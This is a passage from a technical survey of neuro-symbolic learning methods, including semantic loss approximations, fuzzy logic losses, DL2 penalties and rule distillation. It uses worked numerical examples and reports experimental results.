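In *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) break a rule into parts small enough to compile, such as "each digit appears once in this row". Training starts by multiplying the probabilities of the parts, which only approximates the probability of the whole rule when parts share variables. In a Sudoku, the constraints on a row and a column can push the cell they share towards different digits.

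Semantic strengthening repairs the worst of these errors as training goes on:

1. Every few passes over the data, the algorithm takes each pair of parts that share a variable and measures their mutual information, which is how much knowing whether one part holds reveals about the other.
2. It compiles the pairs with the highest values into joint circuits, so that the calculation within each pair becomes exact.
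3. Training resumes, and the process repeats until the computing budget runs out.

On the Warcraft maps, the share of fully correct routes was 44.8% with labels only, 50.4% with independent parts and 61.2% with strengthening. For Sudokus with ten missing entries, the shares were 16.8%, 22.1% and 28.0%. Oddly, the approximation did better on Warcraft than exact semantic loss, which reached 50.9% from the same 44.8% baseline in the 2024 experiments. Separate tuning may explain the difference, but an inexact count seems unlikely to be what limits accuracy on this task.

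*A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) trains a second neural network to imitate the counting. For the digit-sum task, it generates random probabilities for the digits, draws digits from them, adds the numbers with an ordinary program, and trains the second network to predict the sum from the probabilities. This requires no real images, so training data is unlimited. The digit reader then learns from real images and their sums, with gradients flowing back through the second network instead of a circuit.

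With two 15-digit numbers, A-NeSI got about 76% of sums right. That is close to the ceiling, since a classifier that reads each digit with 99% accuracy gets all 30 right 74% of the time. Exact inference would have to consider around 10¹⁵ combinations for each sum. But A-NeSI's gradient is biased, because every error in the second network distorts the training of the first. This shows on harder tasks, where its accuracy at finding the lowest-cost Warcraft route fell from 94.6% on 12-by-12 maps to 17.1% on 30-by-30 maps. It scored 62% at judging whether a 9-by-9 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku, where guessing gives 50%.

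A more recent option, *DPNL* (2026), replaces the circuit with a search. It fixes variables one by one and stops exploring a branch as soon as the outcome is certain. For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), setting classes 1 and 2 both to true breaks the rule whatever the value of class 3. This branch has probability 0.18, so the allowed probability is at most 0.82. Setting only class 1 to true satisfies the rule and has probability 0.336, so the allowed probability is between 0.336 and 0.82. A full search gives the exact value, 0.488. A variant, ApproxDPNL, stops early and returns the two bounds, which always contain the true value. The bounds can be wide if time runs out, but unlike with A-NeSI, the user knows how large the error might be.

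The 2024 hardness study tested a range of approximation methods on 274 formulas from model-counting competitions. It compared the direction of each estimated gradient with that of the true gradient, where a score of 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. WeightME averaged 0.72 to 0.82, depending on the year of the competition. The best fuzzy logic method, which runs in time proportional to the length of the formula, averaged 0.54 to 0.64. Plain sampling with 10,000 draws stayed below 0.04. On a simpler formula about road scenes, WeightME reached 0.96 and the fuzzy method 0.92.

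Maene and colleagues then used the fast methods to optimise the probabilities for 33 easier formulas, and none of the methods could do it consistently. This is discouraging, because exact solvers handled the same formulas easily. However, the test only includes formulas that exact solvers can manage, since otherwise there is no true gradient to compare with. It can't show which method is best on the formulas where people need an approximation.

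### Two valid answers and independent outputs

The other limit remains even when counting is free. The standard loss assumes that, given the input, the network's outputs are independent. Suppose a rule requires exactly one of two outputs to be true, and the network predicts probabilities p and q. The allowed probability is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

At (0.5, 0.5), the probability that exactly one output is true is 0.5, because independent draws produce both or neither half of the time. It reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a photograph is so blurred that either answer is equally likely, the right prediction gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and gives no probability to both or neither, which no pair of independent probabilities can express.

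Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that semantic loss therefore makes networks overconfident. The point (0.5, 0.5) is a saddle, where the slopes are zero but any small difference between p and q grows. At (0.6, 0.4) the allowed probability is 0.52, and its slopes are +0.2 for p and −0.2 for q, so training moves towards (1, 0). From (0.4, 0.6), it would move towards (0, 1). The network becomes certain of one answer because of a small initial difference, even though the photograph gives no evidence for it.

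They prove that, in general, independent outputs satisfy a rule with certainty only if some of them are fixed at 0 or 1 and those fixed values alone guarantee the rule. The number of outputs that must be fixed depends on the rule. For "the red and green lights are not both on", fixing red at "off" is enough, and green can have any probability. For "exactly one of two", both outputs must be fixed, and for a ranking of n items, all n² must be. When a rule requires every output to be fixed, its perfect solutions are isolated points, so a network at the wrong one can reach another only by passing through predictions with a higher loss.

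In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) reject this conclusion. They blame the lack of negative examples, which are inputs known to break the rule. In their experiment, two images of handwritten digits stand for a red and a green light, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". Each pair is labelled only by whether it obeys the rule "at most one light is on". Two separate networks, one per light, learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly from these labels. When trained without the negative examples, they predicted "both off" for every pair, even when both lights were on.

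They also tried a single network with a softmax over all four combinations, which can express any mixture, but it did worse. For every pair that obeyed the rule, it put most of the probability on the same combination, whatever the images showed. The label "allowed" doesn't distinguish between the three allowed combinations, and nothing else in this network ties a combination to what is in the images. A more expressive output therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. In their own small test, van Krieken and colleagues also found that a softmax over combinations drifted towards certainty, though less strictly than independent outputs did.

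The reply doesn't change the mathematics of "exactly one of two". A negative example lowers the total probability of the allowed combinations for its own input, but for a blurred photograph that obeys the rule, that total still reaches 1 only at the outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The experiment couldn't have revealed this problem, because its images were clear and each pair had one correct answer. Using "at most one" also helped, because under "exactly one" a network that swapped "on" and "off" in every reading would fit all the labels, positive and negative. This reasoning shortcut would arise however expressive the outputs were.

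Negative examples aren't always available, either. They make sense when the label records whether the rule holds. In the tasks of Xu and colleagues, the rule holds for every correct output, so there are no negative examples.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires make a better point about semi-supervised learning, where semantic loss is added to a loss on labels. Suppose that half of a set of indistinguishable photographs have the label (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Cross-entropy, summed over both outputs, is lowest at (0.5, 0.5). Adding semantic loss with a weight w leaves the minimum there as long as w is below 1. At w = 3, there are two minima, at about (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). Xu and colleagues nearly always used a weight of 0.005, which is far too small to move the minimum on such inputs. On unlabelled photographs, however, no label loss counteracts semantic loss as it pushes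 the outputs towards certainty.

They also argue that independence doesn't restrict what a system can express, because one can build any distribution from independent choices and deterministic rules. This is correct for the two-output example. If someone designs a hidden coin for the network to predict, and defines the first output as "heads" and the second as "tails", a fair coin gives exactly the even mixture and the rule always holds. But the outputs are then no longer independent, so this is a different model from the one van Krieken and colleagues criticise.

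So the two sides are largely right about different situations. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) makes much the same distinction. If the input fully determines the answer, independent outputs can express the truth, although training may still fail to find it. If part of the scene is hidden, as when something blocks a self-driving car's view, independent outputs can't express the truth.

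### Favouring one valid answer

Neuro-symbolic entropy regularisation, the penalty that Ahmed and colleagues added to semantic loss, accepts that the network will settle on one answer and tries to make it a valid one. Unlike an ordinary entropy penalty, it doesn't reward confidence in forbidden outputs such as "no class". For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), the calculation goes as follows:

1. Keep the three allowed outputs, with probabilities 0.336, 0.096 and 0.056.
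2. Divide by their sum, 0.488, to get 0.689, 0.197 and 0.115.
3. Compute the entropy of these numbers, which is −Σ r ln r over the three values r, or about 0.83. The maximum for three outputs is ln 3, about 1.10.
4. Add this entropy, times a weight, to the label loss and the semantic loss.

Listing the allowed outputs is impossible for large rules, but we can compute the entropy from the circuit instead. At an "and" gate, the entropies of the inputs add up, because the inputs share no variables. At an "or" gate, the entropy equals the entropy of the choice between the branches plus the average entropy within them. In the three-class circuit, the top gate chooses between "class 1" and "class 2 or 3" with probabilities 0.689 and 0.311, which contributes 0.62. The choice between classes 2 and 3 has an entropy of 0.66 but arises only 31% of the time, so it contributes 0.21. The total is again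 0.83. The computation takes time proportional to the circuit's size, as it does for semantic loss.

On the 4-by-4 grid, this penalty made most of the remaining invalid paths valid. It works when each input has one right answer and the network is only uncertain which one it is. It makes the output for the blurred photograph worse because it strengthens the push away from (0.5, 0.5).

Van Krieken and colleagues tried the opposite by rewarding high entropy over the allowed outputs. Their rule was that the two lights cannot both be on. With independent outputs and an entropy weight of 0.1, the trained network still gave 2.3% probability to the forbidden combination. With a softmax over the four combinations, the same weight spread the probability almost evenly over the three allowed ones. A weight of 0.01 kept much of the network's initial preference among those three, but the researchers expect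 such a weight to be very hard to find in practice.

### Giving forbidden outputs zero probability

A semantic probabilistic layer removes the forbidden outputs from the prediction and rescales the rest. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the layer as dividing the network's probability for each allowed output by the total probability of all allowed outputs, which is computed with the same kind of circuit. The prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) becomes 0.689 for class 1, 0.197 for class 2 and 0.115 for class 3, and every other combination has probability 0. At test time, the layer returns the most probable allowed output.

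For "exactly one of two", the raw prediction (0.5, 0.5) gives each valid answer a probability of 0.25, and dividing by 0.5 turns this into even odds with no chance of both or neither. The layer can thus express the mixture that independent outputs can't. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this doesn't rescue a network trained to minimise semantic loss, which will have moved to a corner anyway. But a layer trains differently, by minimising the negative logarithm of the corrected probability of the true label:

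layer loss = −ln (probability of the correct output ÷ allowed probability) = cross-entropy − semantic loss.

The layer's loss is the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss. If class 1 is correct in the example, this is 1.09 − 0.72 = 0.37. Because the layer discards forbidden outputs, the network only has to learn to choose between the allowed ones. However, an unlabelled input provides no training signal, since the corrected prediction always satisfies the rule.

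A layer on top of independent outputs still can't express every distribution. A ranking of four items has 24 valid answers, and 16 numbers are too few to set all their probabilities freely. Semantic probabilistic layers can therefore use a mixture, in which the network predicts several sets of independent probabilities and a weight for each set. Even without the layer, the sets (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with a weight of one half, can represent an even split between the two valid answers to "exactly one of two". Van Krieken and colleagues prove that two sets are enough to connect the isolated solutions, so training can move between them without raising the loss. But the number of sets needed to express every distribution over valid answers can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

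In *A-NeSI*'s comparison, the layer found the cheapest route on 78.2% of 12-by-12 Warcraft maps, while semantic loss reached at most 55.0%, with the entropy term added. On 30-by-30 maps the layer ran out of time, because it needs the exact count for every prediction as well as every training step.

The layer also depends more heavily on the rule being right. If the rule wrongly excludes an output, the layer gives that output zero probability, and no amount of training data can make the network predict it. With semantic loss, a mistaken rule still biases training, but the labels can partly correct the bias.

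## Fuzzy logic losses and why the wording of a rule matters

A fuzzy logic loss avoids the slow count that semantic loss needs. It treats each prediction as a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the truth value of the whole rule one connective at a time. The loss is either one minus this value or the negative logarithm of this value. Logicians developed fuzzy logic for vague statements such as "this person is tall", so a truth value of 0.8 doesn't mean a probability of 0.8. In training, however, the truth values of the predictions usually come straight from the network's sigmoid or softmax outputs.

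Three versions are standard. The last row applies them to the photograph from the first section, with 0.8 for "shark" and 0.3 for "fish".

| | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a and b | max(a + b − 1, 0) | ab | min(a, b) |
| a or b | min(a + b, 1) | a + b − ab | max(a, b) |
| if a then b | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 1 − a + ab | max(1 − a, b) |
| Shark → Fish | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.3 |

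The product version gives 0.44, which is also the probability of an allowed output. Its operators treat the parts of a formula as independent events, which gives the exact probability as long as no variable appears twice. For such a rule, the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the product truth value.

In the table, "if a then b" means "not a, or b". Fuzzy logics also have a residual implication, which is fully true whenever b is at least as large as a. Otherwise, its value is b in Gödel logic and b/a in product logic. In Łukasiewicz logic, the residual implication has the same formula as "not a, or b".

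### Rules about many objects

Fuzzy losses need little computation because a formula can be evaluated in time proportional to its length, without compiling it into a circuit. They also handle first-order rules directly, by evaluating the rule for each object in the current training batch and combining the results into a single truth value for "for all".

Suppose a rule has truth values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three photographs. If "for all" is a repeated "and", the result is 0.1 in Gödel logic (the minimum), 0.072 in product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz logic. The plain average is 0.6. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, also study a family of averages that gives more weight to the worst cases:

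1 − [ (1/n) × Σ (1 − xᵢ)^p ]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the plain average, and with p = 2 it gives 0.46 for the three photographs.

These choices lead to very different training. The minimum has a slope only for the photograph with 0.1. If that photograph is a genuine exception, such as a raven painted red, training pushes only against a correct prediction. The Łukasiewicz version has no slope unless the truth values add up to more than n − 1. Van Krieken and his co-authors prove that this holds for only 1/n! of possible inputs, or one in 3.6 million for ten objects. In the product version, a few low values shrink the slopes of all the others, but taking the logarithm fixes this by making the slope for each object 1/xᵢ, as in cross-entropy. The plain average has the same slope for every object and doesn't distinguish "for all" from "there exists", for which one would normally use the maximum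 or an average that favours high values.

In Logic Tensor Networks, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, each predicate, such as "is a shark", is a neural network that takes an object and returns a truth value. Fuzzy connectives and averages combine these values, so the gradient flows from the rule back into the predicates. *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (Upreti and Belle, 2026) uses the framework to train a network that generates points in the plane. One of its rules requires every point to lie on a grid and each of the grid's four cells to contain at least one point. The second requirement concerns the whole batch, since a single point is not enough to establish that a cell is empty.

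Evaluating only a batch makes the truth value of "for all" vary from batch to batch. The rules also add computation. In the experiments of van Krieken and colleagues, training took 35 minutes without rules and 1 hour 52 minutes with them.

### Penalties for numerical comparisons

Many rules compare numbers, for example "the probability of fish must be at least the probability of shark". Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, translate such rules into a penalty that is 0 when the rule holds and has no upper limit:

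- x ≤ y becomes max(x − y, 0)
- "and" becomes addition
- "or" becomes multiplication

With 0.8 for shark and 0.3 for fish, the penalty for the rule above is 0.5. A sum of penalties is zero only if every part is zero, and a product is zero if at least one part is, so the arithmetic matches the logic wherever the penalty is zero. DL2 has no operation for "not", because no number is the natural opposite of a penalty of 0. Instead, DL2 moves the negation inwards until it reverses a comparison. For example, "if shark is at least 0.5, then fish is at least 0.5" becomes "shark is below 0.5, or fish is at least 0.5", with a penalty of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

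DL2's penalties depend on units. The false statement 21 ≤ 20 has a penalty of 1, and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 has a penalty of 1,000. Fuzzy logics usually have no comparison operator, so *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024) adapts one from *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023). It divides the excess by |x| + |y| and subtracts the result from 1, which gives both statements a truth value of about 0.976.

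### An undecided network with a perfect score

A network can give each class a probability of one third under the rule "exactly one of three classes". In Łukasiewicz logic, the clause "at least one class" then has the truth value min(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, 1) = 1. The clause "not class 1 or not class 2" has the value min(2/3 + 2/3, 1) = 1, as do the clauses for the other two pairs. All four clauses are fully true, so the loss is zero even though the network is undecided. The semantic loss for the same probabilities is about 0.81.

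The same thing happens with every softmax output. The probabilities add up to 1, which makes the first clause fully true. No two of them add up to more than 1, so their negations add up to at least 1, which makes the other clauses fully true as well. The truth value is therefore constant, and its gradient is zero.

Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to add a fuzzy baseline to their experiments on handwritten digits. They wrote the exactly-one rule in two ways, using Łukasiewicz operators from probabilistic soft logic, which rule distillation also uses in its teacher. They report that the first encoding always equalled 1 and was therefore useless. The second stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not produce a useful training signal, so they left the baseline out.

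Their appendix prints both encodings, but in an order that doesn't match this account. With the operators they list, the second encoding, which consists of the four clauses above, is the constant one. The first has misplaced negation signs, so it requires exactly two of the three classes and would give 0 for every softmax output. They presumably meant a list of the allowed cases: "class 1 and no other, or class 2 and no other, or class 3 and no other". The truth value of that list is 2p − 1, where p is the largest probability, or 0 if p is below one half. It comes within 0.01 of 1 only if p is above 0.995, so the report would fit a network that was already very confident about nearly every image.

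The failed baseline is therefore evidence against using Łukasiewicz operators for this rule, but it is weak evidence about other fuzzy losses. Łukasiewicz operators are still used, for instance in *Modal Logic Neural Networks* by Sulc and Naddour (2025), which adds operators for necessity and possibility.

### Equivalent formulas, different losses

The four clauses and the three allowed cases are equivalent, but their fuzzy truth values at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) can differ:

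| Version | Four clauses | Three allowed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.494 | 0.382 |
| Gödel | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability of an allowed output | 0.444 | 0.444 |

In Łukasiewicz logic, the same prediction is fully true under one wording and fully false under the other, and neither wording gives a usable gradient at this point. The values in product logic differ between the two wordings because each variable appears several times.

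Gödel logic happens to agree on these two formulas, but it also depends on wording. If X has a truth value of 0.9 and Y has 0.6, then "X" has the value 0.9 and "X, and Y or not Y" has the value 0.6. In ordinary logic, the addition changes nothing because it is always true. In Gödel logic, it makes training raise the value of Y, which the rule leaves open, instead of the value of X.

DL2 has the same weakness. Repeating a comparison with "and" doubles its penalty, while repeating it with "or" squares the penalty, so 0.5 becomes 0.25.

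Wording can also decide whether training succeeds. Consider the rule "if a then c, otherwise b", which one can write as clauses or as cases:

- clauses: (not a, or c) and (a, or b)
- cases: (a and c) or (not a, and b)

Van Krieken and colleagues analyse both forms in Gödel logic, using different variable names. When the rule is written as cases, gradient-based training always finds a solution. When it is written as clauses, training succeeded from only 88.8% of random starting points. If training starts at a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the weakest part of the clause version is a, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, "not a" becomes the weakest part and training lowers a again, so a stays stuck around 0.5 and b and c never change.

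A fuzzy logic's departure from ordinary logic can be measured by taking formulas that are always true, such as "P or not P", and averaging their truth values over all possible inputs. Over 22 such formulas, Flinkow and colleagues found averages of 0.93 for Łukasiewicz, 0.79 for product and 0.75 for Gödel logic, where 1 is a perfect score and the implications are those in the first table. But Łukasiewicz logic scores well for the same reason it fails on the undecided network. It gives "P or not P" a value of 1 even at P = 0.5, and does the same for "P or P", which is not always true.

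### Raising the conclusion or lowering the premise

A network can fix a violation of the rule "if a then b" by raising the conclusion b or lowering the premise a. In product logic, the rule's truth value is 1 − a + ab. Raising b increases this value at a rate of a, and lowering a increases it at a rate of 1 − b. Training therefore mostly raises the conclusion if a + b is above 1, and mostly lowers the premise if a + b is below 1.

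For the shark photograph, the rates are 0.8 for raising "fish" and 0.7 for lowering "shark". If the two values are adjusted directly along the gradient until the rule is fully true, a² − (1 − b)² stays constant at 0.15, so "fish" ends at 1 and "shark" at √0.15, or about 0.39. The network's confidence in "shark" falls by about half, even though "shark" was the reason to conclude "fish". Semantic loss has the same effect because the two losses are identical for this rule.

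The table compares the rates for different implications. In the second case, the network is fairly sure that neither statement is true.

| Implication | a = 0.8, b = 0.3: raise b / lower a | a = 0.1, b = 0: raise b / lower a |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gödel | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Residual Gödel | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Residual product | 1.25 / 0.47 | 10 / 0 |

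The residual product implication raises the conclusion most strongly when the premise is almost certainly false, and the residual Gödel implication never lowers the premise. Van Krieken and his co-authors argue that raising the conclusion instead of lowering the premise is usually the wrong choice. If a network labels something as a raven that isn't black, the "raven" label is more likely to be the mistake, because the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than ravens.

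### Experimental comparisons

They tested this on handwritten digits, with labels on 1% of the images. The rules linked pairs of images through a learned predicate "same". For example, two images that both show a zero are "same", and if one of two "same" images shows a zero, so does the other. Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy, with a spread of about 0.2 points. With matching operators throughout, product logic reached 96.5%, Gödel logic 95.3% and Łukasiewicz logic 94.9%.

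In the product run, only 8% of the gradient raised conclusions, and 72% of that went to conclusions that were true, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Of the gradient that lowered premises, 99% was correct. That is roughly the chance level, because two random digits are rarely both zeros, which makes lowering the premise a safe choice on this task.

They then fixed a mixture of operators and changed one at a time. The Łukasiewicz implication reached 96.0% and the residual Gödel implication 90.5%, although the two differ only in whether they lower the premise. For "for all", the logarithm of the product reached 96.3%, the average with p = 2 96.2%, the minimum 86.6% and the Łukasiewicz version 78.2%. An operator's effect also depends on the operators used with it. On a second set of rules about pairs of digits that add up to 9, product "and" and "or" reached 96.1% with matching operators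 but 20.3% in the mixture.

The best result, 98.0%, came from using both sets of rules, a mixture of operators, a simpler optimiser and a modified product implication that flattens the slopes where the rule already holds. Mixing operators from different logics breaks more of the usual logical equivalences, so the most accurate system is also one of the more sensitive to how a rule is worded.

Flinkow and colleagues compared DL2 with fuzzy logics on other tasks. During training, they searched near each image for an input that broke the rule. They balanced the rule penalty against the label loss automatically, so that a badly chosen weight wouldn't put one logic at a disadvantage. The "rule holds" columns give the share of test images for which a similar search found no violation.

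| Training (results in %) | Traffic signs: accuracy | Traffic signs: rule holds | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 98.7 | 63.6 | 62.8 | 37.0 |
| DL2 | 98.3 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 98.1 | 94.2 | 18.7 | 97.1 |
| Product | 98.3 | 92.8 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| Gödel (residual) | 98.3 | 93.6 | 58.9 | 86.1 |

The traffic-sign rule uses "and" and "or" to require that the total probability of each group of similar signs, such as speed limits, be either very high or very low. All the logics helped, with little drop in accuracy, and the fuzzy ones were within 1.5 points of each other. Without repeated runs, this gap is too small to rank them.

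The CIFAR-10 rules are implications, such as "if the probability of cat is at least 0.1, then dog is at least as probable as frog". Product logic did worst on these rules, though it had done best on the digit pairs. The premise was nearly always false on the digit pairs, so lowering its truth value was nearly always right. In the CIFAR-10 example, the premise is true whenever the photograph shows a cat, and a network can satisfy the rule by no longer recognising cats. The network trained with residual Gödel logic, which never lowers the premise's truth value, kept most of its accuracy.

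How a logic translates comparisons also matters. Another rule limited the change in each class probability to 0.1 when the pixels of a handwritten digit changed slightly. It held for 0.02% of test images without rule training, 80.8% with DL2 and 93.5% with the relative comparison. Accuracy fell from 99.2% without rule training to 93.0% with DL2 and 91.0% with the relative comparison. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong slopes matter more than the logical properties they examined, and that working out which kinds of rule need which kinds of slope is more useful than looking for a single best logic.

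## Rule distillation: learning from a teacher corrected by rules

Rule distillation trains the network to imitate a corrected version of its prediction, whereas semantic loss and fuzzy losses measure how badly the prediction breaks a rule. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* and tested it on judging whether a review is positive or negative and on finding names of people, places and organisations in text.

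The word "distillation" comes from an older technique, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one that has already finished training. In rule distillation, the teacher isn't a second network, and it changes whenever the student does. Training repeats four steps:

1. The student predicts labels for a small batch of training examples.
2. The algorithm moves these predictions towards the rules while changing them as little as possible. This is the projection, and its results are the teacher's predictions.
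3. The student's weights take one gradient step on a mix of two losses, one measured against the true labels and one against the teacher's predictions.
4. The next batch starts again from the updated student.

After training, one can use the student alone, or use the teacher by projecting the student's predictions one last time. The student is faster, and it still works when the rule can't be evaluated at prediction time.

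### The projection

Let p(y) be the probability that the student gives to an output y, and let r(y) be the truth value, between 0 and 1, that a grounding of a rule has if the output is y. Each rule has a confidence λ. The teacher q is the distribution that minimises

KL(q ‖ p) + C × Σ λ × (1 − average of r under q),

where the sum runs over all groundings. The KL divergence, Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)), measures how far q has moved from p, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The second term charges for whatever each grounding still lacks to be fully true. C sets the price, and Hu and colleagues used C = 6 in all their experiments.

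This problem has an exact solution:

q(y) = p(y) × exp(−C × Σ λ × (1 − r(y))) ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An output that fully satisfies every rule keeps its weight, and any shortfall reduces an output's weight exponentially. When there are only a few possible outputs, computing the teacher takes almost no time.

A rule with infinite confidence is a hard rule. For hard rules, the projection gives the same result as a semantic probabilistic layer, and the KL divergence between teacher and student equals the semantic loss. For the prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and the rule "exactly one class", the divergence and the loss are both about 0.72. The student's cross-entropy against a fixed teacher also has the same gradients as semantic loss, so imitating the teacher is another way of computing semantic loss when the rules are hard. Rule distillation differs in that it also handles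 soft rules and changes the balance between rules and labels during training.

### "A but B"

The rule for reviews applies to sentences of the form "A but B", such as "you can taste it, but there's no fizz". B usually determines the sentiment of the whole sentence, so the rule requires the sentence to be positive if and only if B is. To evaluate the rule, the student also has to classify B separately.

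Suppose the student gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.70 of being positive, and clause B a probability of 0.10. The rule consists of two implications, "if the sentence is positive, B is positive" and "if B is positive, the sentence is positive". Hu and colleagues evaluate each implication with Łukasiewicz operators and then average the two:

- If the label is "positive", the implications have truth values of 0.10 and 1, so the rule has 0.55.
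- If the label is "negative", they have 1 and 0.90, so the rule has 0.95.

With C = 6 and λ = 1, the projection gives:

- positive: 0.70 × exp(−6 × 0.45) = 0.70 × 0.067 = 0.047
- negative: 0.30 × exp(−6 × 0.05) = 0.30 × 0.741 = 0.222

Dividing by their sum, 0.269, gives the teacher's prediction, which is about 0.17 positive and 0.83 negative. This prediction minimizes the sum of the KL divergence and the rule penalty, which is 0.59 + 0.72 = 1.31. Leaving the prediction at 0.70 positive gives 0 + 1.98 = 1.98, and switching to a certain "negative" gives 1.20 + 0.30 = 1.50.

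Averaging the two implications weakens the correction. One of them is always fully true, so the average never falls below 0.5, and the rule can change the odds of "positive" by a factor of at most 20 in either direction. If the student were 99% sure that a sentence was positive and B were certainly negative, the teacher would still give "positive" a probability of 83%. In a footnote, Hu and colleagues mention a version that uses the Łukasiewicz "and" instead of the average, and call it probably more intuitive. With that version, the truth values in the earlier example would be 0.10 and 0.90, and the teacher would give "positive" a probability of only 2%.

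### Mixing labels with the teacher's predictions

The loss for each example is

(1 − π) × cross-entropy against the true label + π × cross-entropy against the teacher.

The imitation weight π starts at zero because an untrained student produces a poor teacher. For reviews, Hu and colleagues set π = 1 − 0.95^t, where t is the number of passes over the training data, so π is 0.40 after 10 passes and 0.64 after 20.

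Mixing the losses has the same effect as training on a mixed label. With π = 0.40 and a teacher prediction of 0.17, the student's target for "positive" is 0.07 if the true label is negative and 0.67 if it is positive. For a sentence without "but", the teacher's prediction equals the student's and adds no gradient, so the gradient comes only from the true label, with its weight reduced to 1 − π.

Because each new teacher starts from the current student, corrections accumulate. If the student copied the teacher perfectly and B stayed at 0.10, the probability of "positive" would fall from 0.70 to 0.17, then 0.02, then 0.002. The true labels limit this fall, but less as π grows. Suppose B is at 0.10 but the whole sentence is positive, an exception to the rule. The student then settles above 0.5 only while π is below about 0.55. The schedule puts π above that from the 16th pass on, so the student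 would then settle on the rule's answer instead of the true label.

### Posterior regularisation

The projection comes from *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010), which presents a method for training models with few or no labels. Its running example is a model that tags each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Without labels, the tags tend to capture the most common patterns in the text, which may have little to do with grammar. People know in advance, for example, that a sentence should contain at least one verb.

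Building this rule into the model would be awkward, because each tag in the model depends only on the previous one, but enforcing the rule requires tracking whether a verb has occurred so far. Posterior regularisation leaves the model unchanged and applies the rule to its predictions during training. It also weakens the rule to require only that the expected number of verbs be at least one.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the three words of a sentence are independent and have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of being verbs. The expected number of verbs is 0.6. The smallest change that raises it to 1 multiplies each word's odds of being a verb by about 2.08, giving probabilities of 0.34, 0.47 and 0.19. The projected distribution still gives 28% probability to a sentence with no verb, down from 50%. Because the correction constrains only the expected number of verbs, it can be applied to each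 word separately and needs no more memory than the original model.

Training alternates between computing this projection and refitting the model to the projected tags. Ganchev and colleagues prove that no round lowers their objective, which is the model's fit to the data minus the KL divergence between its predictions and the nearest predictions that satisfy the constraint.

Hu and colleagues replaced the refitting with gradient steps on a neural network. They fixed the penalty for a violation in advance, whereas posterior regularisation has to search for the right factor, such as 2.08. They also applied the teacher to the labelled examples that the student learns from, which they found crucial for good results. With labels on 5% of a standard set of film reviews and the rest unlabelled, their teacher reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for a version that applied the rule only to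 unlabelled sentences.

A model trained to fit the projected predictions may not satisfy the constraints on new text, so in their 2010 work Ganchev and colleagues sometimes projected again at prediction time. This helped when they matched words between a sentence and its translation. They could not do it for a grammar parser that had learned from English translations, because new sentences came without a translation.

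### The 2016 results

Hu and colleagues used a small convolutional network for reviews and a recurrent network for names. They trained and tested the convolutional network on two sets of film reviews, SST2 (6,920 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences) and MR, and on a set of product reviews, CR. For the recurrent network, they used the CoNLL-2003 dataset.

| Task (results in %) | Base network | Student | Teacher |
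|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, accuracy | 87.2 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| MR, accuracy | 81.3 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| CR, accuracy | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.3 |
| Names, F1 | 89.55 | 89.93 | 91.18 |

On SST2, they also compared other ways of using the same rule. Feeding the network only clause B, the part after "but", gave 87.3% accuracy. Training the network normally and projecting its predictions afterwards gave 87.9%. Training the projected predictions directly gave 88.3%, but the network scored only 85.1% without the projection, so it classified clause B poorly.

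The student scored 88.8%, higher than all of these, even though it doesn't use the rule when predicting. Hu and colleagues concluded that distillation had transferred the rule into the network's weights. The teacher's lead over the base network was larger with fewer labels, at 2.6 points with 5% of the training sentences and 2.0 with 30%. However, Hu and colleagues didn't report how much the SST2 figures vary between training runs.

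### Rules that link tags and sentences

On named entity recognition, the student gained only 0.38 points over the base network, while the teacher gained 1.63. The student kept much more of the teacher's improvement on SST2, where it gained 1.6 points and the teacher gained 2.1.

The network gives every word a tag that combines a position with a type. For example, B-PER marks the beginning of a person's name and I-ORG the inside of an organisation's name. Hard rules exclude sequences that make no sense, such as I-ORG directly after B-PER. These rules alone raised the teacher's score to 91.11 and the student's to 89.80.

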